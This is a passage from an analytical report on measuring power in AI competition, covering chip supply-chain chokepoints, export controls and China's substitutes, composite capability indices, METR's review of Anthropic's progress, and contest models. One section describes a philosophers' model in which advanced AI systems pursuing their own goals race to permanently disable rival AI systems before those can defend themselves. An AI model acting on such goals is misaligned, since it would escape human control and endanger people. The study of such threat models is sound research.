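A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the chip with specialised software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to transfer a pattern onto the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can come close to this precision only by exposing the wafer several times, which is slower and produces more defects.

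The foundry cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Memory makers separately stack memory dies on top of one another to make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic dies quickly. In advanced packaging, the last main step, a factory mounts logic and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's Blackwell chip as two large logic dies joined to eight stacks of memory, so the number of Blackwells that Nvidia can make is the smallest of three quantities:

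chips = min(logic dies / 2, memory stacks / 8, packages)

### How concentrated each stage is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at every stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which regulators use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

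| Stage | Largest suppliers and their share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies, 90% | not available |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | Five companies, 70% | not available |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 |
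| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | 8,100 |

The figures for memory and packaging are for 2025, but the 92% for Taiwan comes from a 2021 source that predates TSMC's production of advanced chips in Arizona. Taiwan's share is probably lower now, and Akimitsu gives no newer estimate.

The largest of the three memory makers has about 57% of the market, and the other two must have about 22% and 21% for the squares of the shares to add up to the index of 4,174. Two of the three, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so the market is more concentrated by country than by company.

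### Denying without winning

Suppose suppliers have enough parts for a million Blackwells. If the largest memory maker stops selling and nobody can replace it, the remaining 43% of the memory is enough for 430,000 chips. If TSMC stops packaging instead, only 100,000 chips can be made. If both stop, the number is still 100,000, because the remaining memory is more than enough for the chips that can still be packaged. Adding the separate losses of 57% and 90% would wrongly imply a loss of 147% of production.

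The balance-of-power model has no good place for this kind of power. Imagine three actors that each control the whole of one necessary stage. No chips come out unless all three cooperate, so each has a veto and no two can win together. For resources r₁, r₂ and r₃ to describe this under the more-than-half rule, every pair must hold at most R/2:

r₁ + r₂ ≤ R/2, r₁ + r₃ ≤ R/2, r₂ + r₃ ≤ R/2

If three actors each control a chokepoint, no two can win without the third. In a model where winning takes more than half of the total power R, each pair must therefore hold at most R/2. Adding these three conditions gives 2R ≤ 1.5R, which is impossible, so no three power values can represent the chokepoints. A modeller can instead raise the threshold for winning to unanimity, or record what each actor can stop separately from what it can build.

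A chokepoint is also hard to transfer. In the five-actor example, E saved itself by ceding 30 units to A, but ASML cannot sign over 30% of its ability to build EUV machines. It can promise to keep selling, but it could later break that promise. Outsiders can observe market shares fairly well, but the power to deny supply also depends on how long a customer would need to find a substitute, which is much harder to know.

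### How quickly a cut-off works

Chips already in data centres keep running when deliveries stop, so an actor that gets no new ones loses share only as fast as the world's stock grows. If that stock doubles every nine months, an actor with 20% of the world's compute would fall to about 16% after three months, 10% after nine and 5% after eighteen. Cutting off an actor's supply of new chips therefore has little effect in a contest that ends within a few months and a very large effect in one that lasts several years.

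These figures apply when a supplier refuses one customer and serves the rest. If a war stopped TSMC's factories for everybody, the stock of compute would stop growing and each owner's share would stay roughly the same, so the largest owners would keep their lead.

A supply cutoff also takes longer to have an effect the further the supplier is from the finished chip. A refusal to sell finished chips affects deliveries almost at once. If ASML stopped selling new machines, its customers would keep printing wafers with the machines they already have, and the damage would come mainly from the factories they could not build or upgrade.

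### China's substitutes

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022, so China is the best available test of what denial achieves. Its leading designer of AI chips, Huawei, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Almost everything about that estimate depends on where the memory comes from:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
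|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled in 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

A third of the chips use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only 16% use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half use none. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of answering a request that needs the most calculation and the least memory traffic, so slower memory reduces its performance less.

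Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. The true gap is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and uses each chip less efficiently.

Even Huawei's small output makes some difference to China's share of AI computing power. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about a million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. If in 2026 Chinese companies added only Huawei's chips and everybody else added only Nvidia's, the Chinese share would fall to 4.3%, compared with 2.3% without Huawei. This estimate leaves out Google's chips, which would lower the Chinese share, and the Nvidia chips that still reach China, which would raise it. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped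 in China in the first half of 2026, against 572,000 from Huawei. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's chief, Eric Xu, claimed in the autumn that its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, which may be true of a later period than the one IDC counted.

Chinese memory makers are expanding, but Epoch AI doubts that this will be enough. In 2028 Nvidia would still have about 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers could give Huawei, and would get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would therefore produce around 1% of Nvidia's compute. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach only about 11%.

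### Lithography

The second factor, compute per gigabyte, depends largely on logic dies, where China's obstacle is lithography. SMIC, its leading foundry, has no EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-produced process has half the transistor density of the TSMC process Nvidia is about to use, and expects the gap to stay at about a factor of two until 2030.

China has begun to replace the older machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, and chip factories are now testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a plan for about five machines this year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps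 examined*.

These deliveries came a month after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which predicted commercial-scale immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. The forecast could still be right, since five machines still undergoing tests are not commercial scale, though ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the deliveries as an embarrassment for it. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production in two to five years. The gap between these predictions shows how poorly outsiders can judge the strength of a chokepoint.

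There is more agreement on EUV. A Chinese prototype machine finished in early 2025 can generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip by late that year. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a start-up called Langdao Silex has since shown a separate 15-watt light source. ASML's production machines use hundreds of watts. The start-up promises a commercial product in three to five years, but the experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

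### How denial feeds its own substitutes

Customers that cannot buy from the leading supplier buy from others. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its factory equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories that run mostly on Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

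Software support for Chinese chips is also growing. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's chips (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). For years, developers had tuned such software to Nvidia's chips, and every company that switched to other chips had to solve the same problems again.

It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. China had subsidised its chip industry for years before 2022. The revenue of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose more than sevenfold in a year, but the company credits larger factories, better production and high prices during a worldwide memory shortage. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway, especially where Chinese suppliers were already close to matching foreign ones. In EUV, they have delayed China by many years. A supplier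 that expects one decisive contest can use up its power to deny access, but it has a reason to save that power if it expects several.

### Who can say no

Market share shows which company supplies a stage of the chain, but other actors may be able to stop that company from selling. US export law covers some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses American equipment and design software in its factories, so Washington can restrict what it makes for Chinese customers. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) notes that the October 2022 controls reached foundries and allied toolmakers not named in the text of the controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access extends the same approach to foreign data centres.

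ASML, the Dutch government and the US government can each obstruct the sale of an EUV machine to China, though Washington may need Dutch cooperation to do it. A modeller who credited each of them with ASML's 100% share of EUV production would count the same machines three times. But the power to block sales isn't a fixed total divided among them, because the Dutch government's veto doesn't shrink when Washington acquires one.

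None of these governments can make lithography machines itself, so if ASML's engineers stopped work, an order from Washington would not produce any. Denying equipment to a rival through a foreign company also costs that company money, and its government may eventually object. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% to 14% between the first and second quarters of 2026, partly because of the restrictions and partly because Chinese factories are buying Chinese tools. If the United States had to act without its allies, it would control fewer chokepoints than its row in a table might suggest.

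### China's hold on minerals

China has chokepoints of its own further up the chain. It makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in power electronics and optical components, and processes about 90% of rare earths and 93% of graphite, according to Akimitsu.

Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing access to a material such as gallium, and that its price hardly matters. A rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a component, multiplying its price by ten would make the component only 0.9% more expensive. But a factory that needs gallium can't make the component without it.

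China has used its power over mineral supplies. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. It put controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and widened them that October, then suspended the wider controls as part of a deal between Presidents Xi and Trump (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Bresnick argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technological détente, including looser limits on AI chips. This is one analyst's interpretation, but the order of events fits it.

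The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended too. On 24 November 2026, eight days after the US filed its remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry extended that suspension to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension lasts two months, whereas the first suspension lasted a year. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill. Its short term also lets China threaten to restore the ban every few weeks. A separate ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force.

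China's position may be easier to erode than ASML's. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which many countries have, and China mines 69% of the world's rare earths but processes 90%. Other countries lack refineries more than they lack ore. Building refineries would take years and probably subsidies, since Chinese refineries can undercut new ones, but it would not require inventing a machine, as competing with ASML would.

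### Vetoes built into chips

A supplier's refusal to sell affects only future chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explores how to extend denial to chips already in use. The mutual veto described earlier relies on operating licences. A narrower version would let each bloc of states block only training runs that push beyond existing models, or large new deployments. Its designers, Aarne and Petrie, want lagging states to be able to use the veto to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology, and don't expect states to exercise it often.

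In the balance-of-power model, two blocs that can each veto everything must each hold exactly half of R, however many chips they own. The veto scheme would give the blocs equal power to block despite their unequal compute, but it would not make them equally able to build anything.

Each bloc would have to trust hardware that its rival may have helped to make. One proposal is to pass every instruction through two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take random samples. If they thoroughly tested one chip in a thousand and a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, the probability of finding at least one would be

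1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If every new chip had the mechanism and the stock kept doubling every nine months, chips without it would still make up half of the world's compute after nine months and a quarter after eighteen. A state that could make its own chips could also leave the scheme gradually, though Aarne and Petrie note that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for leading chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on the same concentration of the supply chain to track new chips under a proposed US–China agreement. They warn that the bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer such an agreement is delayed.

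### A simulation of the chip controls

Le and colleagues tried to simulate who would side with whom over the 2022 export controls. They gave language models the roles of 13 actors, including governments and chip companies, and built each role from public records such as lobbying disclosures and company filings. The models could propose joint action to one another, and they formed 77 coalitions. None included both American and Chinese actors.

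When Le and colleagues told the models to reach across that line, 37 of 72 coalitions did, compared with none under the original prompt. They correctly attribute the difference to the instruction, so the result is mostly evidence of what language models assume. Some of the models were also trained on text written up to about 2024, which may have included accounts of how governments and companies reacted to the controls.

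The project's other tests give little reason to trust its agents over simpler methods. A single model that read everything at once scored 0.77 (1 is perfect) at predicting whether a policy would help or hurt each actor. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after exchanging three rounds of messages. In another test, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership to supply computing power to American researchers. Both companies had committed resources, but separately, as two of six firms that joined a government programme.

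## Composite indices and measures of capability

No single input to AI, such as chips or gallium, represents an actor's power well, so analysts commonly take one of two approaches. Some combine many inputs into one index. Others measure results instead, such as how well an actor's models perform, how many of them it can run, or how soon it could use them against a rival.

### An index with seven dimensions

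Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, give the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. Each total is a weighted average of scores on seven dimensions. The table lists the points that each dimension contributes:

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 9.98 |
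| Education and talent | 15% | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.15 | 6.91 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Social impact covers how widely people have adopted AI in daily life, such as in mobile payments. Li and Yin set the weights by combining expert judgement with data, and kept them low enough that no dimension dominates.

The United States leads on six of the index's seven dimensions, so China could come out ahead only if social impact were weighted more heavily. Its weight would have to rise from 10% to about 31%, with the other six weights reduced proportionally. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used. The United States scores 1.15 times as high as China on this index, while the five largest American owners of compute hold more than twelve times as much compute as all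 Chinese companies combined.

Li and Yin also score seven regions of China, and there the weights matter more. The top three regions are far ahead, but the other four are close together. Suppose a modeller doubles the weight on technical performance to 30% and cuts the other weights in proportion:

| Region | Score for technical performance | Published index | Index with technical performance at 30% |
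|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 25.4 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| Southwest | 27.3 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| Northeast | 37.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| Northwest | 26.7 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

The Northeast rises from sixth of the seven regions to fourth, though nothing in the region has changed.

The regional scores also show that the index isn't additive. China's seven regions total 142.7 points, more than twice the country's own score. The best region's score can't replace the sum either. On the whole index, China scores well above its best region, East China, which has 40.0 points. On technical performance, China scores below East China, with 66.5 (its 9.98 points divided by the 15% weight) against 71.7. So nobody could work out an alliance's score from its members' scores.

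The index improves on the Composite Index of National Capability in one way. Li and Yin measure each indicator against fixed low and high values instead of as a share of the total, so adding a third country can't change the order of the first two. The drawback is that the index is not conserved, because both countries' scores can rise in the same year.

### Power in zettaFLOPS

In June 2026, Clancy and Naugle proposed a measure of national power in AI agents that needs no weights because it doesn't combine its four numbers. The first is the total speed of a nation's AI hardware in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second). The other three are counts of the nation's frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations.

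A zettaFLOPS is about a million H100s if the operations use 16-bit numbers and about half a million if they use 8-bit numbers, so the unit needs a stated number format. Once the format is fixed, values of the first measure can be added together just as chip counts can.

Clancy and Naugle also measure AI sovereignty, which they define as the zettaFLOPS a nation controls divided by the total it uses. A nation that uses 10 zettaFLOPS, 4 of them in foreign data centres, has a sovereignty of 0.6. If its foreign hosts cut off access, it has 6 zettaFLOPS left. A modeller could therefore count all of a nation's compute in a contest where its hosts stay friendly, and only the compute it controls in one where they may not.

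However, the four numbers must be combined into one to serve as rᵢ. If one nation has 10 zettaFLOPS and one new frontier model, and another has 4 zettaFLOPS and three such models, a modeller has to set a weight by deciding how many zettaFLOPS a model is worth. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and leave the choice of weights open.

### How a sum hides a shortage

In a weighted sum, enough of one input can make up for a lack of any other. With Li and Yin's weights, three points of research and development count as much as four points of technical performance. A country with no capable models could score zero for technical performance but, with full marks on everything else, still reach 85 points, well ahead of the United States.

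In Clancy and Naugle's model, a nation with plenty of chips may grow for a time and then stall for lack of the electricity or water to run them. An index that averages these inputs can therefore mislead. Suppose nation M has enough chips for 100 units of compute but enough electricity for only 10, while nation N has enough of each for 40. An equally weighted index gives M 55 points and N 40, even though M can run only 10 units of compute and N can run 40. If M buys chips for another 100 units, its index rises to 105, but it can still run only 10.

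The same error affects estimates of what an attack would achieve. An enemy that destroyed 80 of M's 100 units of chips would lower M's index from 55 to 15 without reducing the compute M can run. An enemy that cut off half of M's electricity would lower the index by only 2.5 points but halve M's compute.

Multiplying the inputs is one way to avoid this. In the measure that Shin built for 144 countries, each country's skill-weighted population gets a boost from AI of

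1 + A × C

where A stands for digital infrastructure and innovation, C stands for regulation and ethics, and both run from 0 to 1. A country with an A of 0.9 and a C of 0 gets no boost. One that scores 0.5 on both gets 25%. If Shin had averaged A and C instead, the two countries would have come out almost level, at 0.45 and 0.5.

Shin found no statistical evidence in his data that A and C reinforce each other, and he presents their product as a planning rule. The case for multiplying inputs, or for counting only the scarcest one, has to come from knowledge of how they work together. That case is very strong for chips and electricity, because chips do nothing without power, but weaker for good regulation, which a country can do without for some time.

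### Scores, task lengths and AI workers

Measuring a model's performance avoids the question of how chips, people and data combine, because performance already reflects all three. The simplest measure is a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems, or on an index of many benchmarks.

Scores on a capability index usually can't be added, because the zero point is often a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. This problem is separate from whether two allies' models would help each other. Suppose developers U, V and W have models that score 90, 80 and 80. The total is 250, and any two can defeat the third. If the makers of the index had placed its zero 75 points higher, the same models would score 15, 5 and 5, and U would be predominant. Moving the zero keeps U's 10-point lead over each of the others but changes whether U outweighs V and W combined.

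METR uses a measure that is easier to interpret. Its researchers rate a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it, as Planned Obsolescence, a blog by METR's Ajeya Cotra, explains. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Time does have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is twice another's. But two allies whose models each have an eight-hour horizon don't have a combined horizon of 16 hours. Together the models could finish a 16-hour job that splits into two independent halves, but either model could also do both halves in turn.

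Horizons also change too fast to be a good measure of an actor's power for long. In January, Cotra made forecasts for 2026, and with ten months of the year left she already thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

The number of AI workers that an actor can run at once fits the balance-of-power model better. Suppose U can run 1,000 copies of a model with a 40-hour horizon, and V can run 5,000 copies of a model with an eight-hour horizon:

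| Type of task | U's workers | V's workers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 hours | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 hours | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Workers in the same row can be added together. An actor can transfer them by leasing out the chips they run on, and over a few months the supply of chips limits the total. But V has five-sixths of the workers for short tasks and none for long ones, so the modeller has to specify the task before counting. The measure amounts to counting compute after excluding the models that aren't good enough for that task.

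Outsiders can't learn how many copies of a model an actor runs by testing the model, since a test involves only a few copies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is loose, but even a ratio of 100 would put two actors with the same model in very different positions.

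### What METR could see at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much outsiders can learn about a developer's capability comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use.

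METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

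News reports made the finding sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure covers benchmark scores, and METR considers the link between those scores and real-world abilities uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly every problem, so a better model can hardly score higher.

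A modeller can use a rate of progress to work out how a lead changes, although the rate does not measure power itself. If a developer improves m times as fast as before and its rival keeps to the old pace, each year adds m − 1 years of old-pace progress to the developer's lead. The lead grows by about five weeks a year with an m of 1.1, eleven months with 1.9, and almost two years with 2.9. The rival may also be speeding up. When METR included models from all developers, it got a figure of 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

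Anthropic's apparent rate of progress also depends on which of its models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models rule that out. METR included those scores in its published chart, so in this case the public learned something it could not have found out by testing.

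METR's review revealed little about the causes of the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic redacted evidence including its estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow its research, and its forecasts for future models. A rival would need all three to judge Anthropic's strength a year from now. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

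An earlier episode suggests how much a developer's public account can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

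Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. Such secrecy is a problem for any model that assumes actors know one another's power. Unlike a country that lets inspectors count its tanks, a developer that proves how good its methods are may have to reveal them, which would let rivals use them. Having an inspector see the evidence and publish only a number partly solves this, but the public has to trust the inspector, who relies on the company for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

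### Attack time, defence time and lag

A lead measured in months matters only if it is long enough for the leader to use. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build on this idea in a model that measures power in time. Their actors are advanced AI systems that pursue their own goals, and they ask whether the first such system could permanently disable the second before the second can protect itself. The same calculation would apply to two companies or two states.

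The model has four durations. Takeoff time (TT) is how long an actor needs to become able to attack or defend at all, and lag time (LT) is how far the second actor starts behind the first. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long it takes to prepare and carry out each. The leader can strike at TT + AT, and the second actor has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore prevails if

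TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time drops out because both actors need the same amount of it.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's cases, the average lag (LT) is 15, the average attack time (AT) is 30 and the average defence time (DT) is 3, which can be read as days. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the second actor has its defence ready on day 18 and the attack comes on day 30, so both survive. Because these figures are uncertain, they treat each one as normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The leader's margin, LT + DT − AT, then has a mean of −12 days and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4 days. The chance that the margin is above zero, meaning that the attack comes before the defence is ready, is about 0.3%. If the average lag were 30 days, that chance would be 75%.

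Resources affect the outcome by changing these durations. Suppose the attack takes 3,000 chip-days of work that divides easily among chips. A leader with 100 chips needs 30 days and fails, but with 200 chips it needs 15 days and succeeds. The second actor can't save itself by doubling its chips after its takeoff, because that would shorten only its defence time, from three days to one and a half. It would be ready on day 16.5, which is still too late.

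A second defender would help more, even if the two never cooperate. The leader would need 6,000 chip-days to disable both, which would take its 200 chips 30 days. It could finish one attack on day 15, but the other defender would be safe by day 18. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also conclude that a single actor is less likely to prevail when it has more opponents to disable.

Time does not behave like the model's single resource in other respects. If one laggard is 15 days behind the leader and another is 40 days behind, sharing everything would leave both about 15 days behind, as with the best-model rule for weights. And the total amount of resources matters here as well as each actor's share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on why small investments in cyber conflict tend to favour the attacker and large ones the defender. Suppose a system has 100 flaws,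 and the attacker and the defender each find a random fraction f of them. The attacker can expect to know of

100 × f × (1 − f)

flaws that the defender has not fixed. That is about 1 if each side finds 1% of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, about 1 if each finds 99% and none if each finds them all. The two sides are equally matched throughout. In a balance-of-power model, multiplying everybody's resources by the same factor changes nothing, but here it can change who wins.

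An actor that could win may still not attack, because it may not know how long its rival's defence will take, or even whether it is ahead. Suppose an actor values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, so it attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it is sure that it leads, its chance may be 90% and it attacks. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the laggard, whose attack would almost certainly fail, its chance is 45% and it holds back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make attacks less likely. Fearon argues that hidden strength can lead both sides to expect victory, which would make attacks more likely. Keeping models private could make actors either overconfident or cautious, so either effect could be larger.

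### Contest success functions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe their inequality as a deterministic contest success function. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning based on the resources both sides commit. According to *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019), the basic requirement is that a side's chance never falls when it adds resources and never rises when its opponent adds them.

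de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, use the formula from the earlier example of three actors competing for one prize. Economists call it the Tullock function:

chance that i beats j = rᵢ^γ / (rᵢ^γ + rⱼ^γ)

The exponent γ sets how much a larger holding helps. If γ is 0, resources make no difference and each side has an even chance. If γ is 1, a side with 60% of the resources has a 60% chance. Dividing the top and bottom by rᵢ^γ gives

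1 / (1 + (rⱼ / rᵢ)^γ)

If i is larger than j, the ratio rⱼ / rᵢ is below 1, so as γ increases, the expression (rⱼ / rᵢ)^γ approaches 0 and i's chance of winning approaches 1. If i is smaller, the ratio is above 1, so the expression grows without limit and i's chance approaches 0. The balance-of-power model's rule that the larger side always wins is therefore the extreme case of the function, in which γ is infinite.

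The table applies this to two contests from the five-actor example. In one, A and E, with 160 units, face the other three, with 140. In the other, E has sent A one unit too many, and A, with 151, faces the other four, with 149. The last column gives the share of all resources that a side needs for a 90% chance of winning.

| γ | 160 against 140 | 151 against 149 | Share needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
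| 0.5 | 51.7% | 50.2% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 53.3% | 50.3% | 90% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 50.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | Just over 50% |

E's error of one unit was fatal under the original rule. With a γ of 2, the error gives A a 50.7% chance against all the others together, barely more than the 50% it would have if E had sent the right amount. But stopping A at exactly half no longer protects E, because A might accept an even chance of taking everything.

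The last column shows how to define a blocking coalition when outcomes are uncertain. If actors attack only when they have at least a 90% chance of winning, and γ is 2, an attacker needs 75% of all resources, so any group with more than 25% can deter an attack. If γ is 10, a group needs about 45% to deter one.

The exponent γ also determines whether the stronger side gains from fighting on average. In the contests that de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues simulate, each side stakes some resources and the winner takes the loser's stake, so the total stays fixed, as in the balance-of-power model. Suppose A stakes 120 and B stakes 50. With a γ of 1, A has a 120/170 chance of winning 50 and a 50/170 chance of losing 120, so on average it gains nothing. With a γ of 2, it gains about 25 on average, and with a γ of 0.5, it loses about 17. A predominant actor is much more likely to emerge from repeated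 contests if γ is above 1.

The function also gives an answer to the question of what adds up. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) contains a proof based on two conditions from Skaperdas. One is that a contestant's chance rises with its own resources. The other is that its chance equals its group's chance multiplied by its chance within the group. Together they imply that

chance of i = fᵢ(rᵢ) / (f₁(r₁) + f₂(r₂) + … + fₙ(rₙ))

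where each f is a function that rises with resources. As long as the members of a group compete separately, the quantity that adds up across them is f(r), which in the Tullock function is r^γ. With a γ of 2, this is the same rule as in Lanchester's square law, under which allies who fight separately add up the squares of their holdings.

Political scientists could estimate γ for wars from the record of who won, but a modeller of AI competition has to guess it from the nature of the contest. It is probably high where customers all want the best model and switch easily, and lower where customers have different needs or a lucky discovery can put a small developer ahead.

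A side with enough resources to win any single contest may still lose overall if it has to fight several at once. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide fixed budgets among several contests and whichever side sends more to a contest wins it. Suppose a side with 120 units sends 40 to each of three equally valuable contests. An opponent with 90 units that knows this can win two of them by sending 45 to each. The larger side can prevent this only by varying its allocation unpredictably. In the simplest version of the game, in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average, the smaller side can still expect to win 90 / (2 × 120), or 37.5%, of the total value. A developer that spreads its chips across research, customers and government contracts is similarly exposed to a smaller rival that puts nearly all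 of its chips into research.

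## Which coalitions can block under each measure

The simplest test of the model is on the compute that the five leading developers use, because Epoch AI estimates all five amounts in the same unit and for the same month, December 2025. Compute amounts below are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | Share of total | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 2/7 |
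| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 2/7 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 1/7 |
| Meta | 996 | 16.3% | 1/7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 1/7 |

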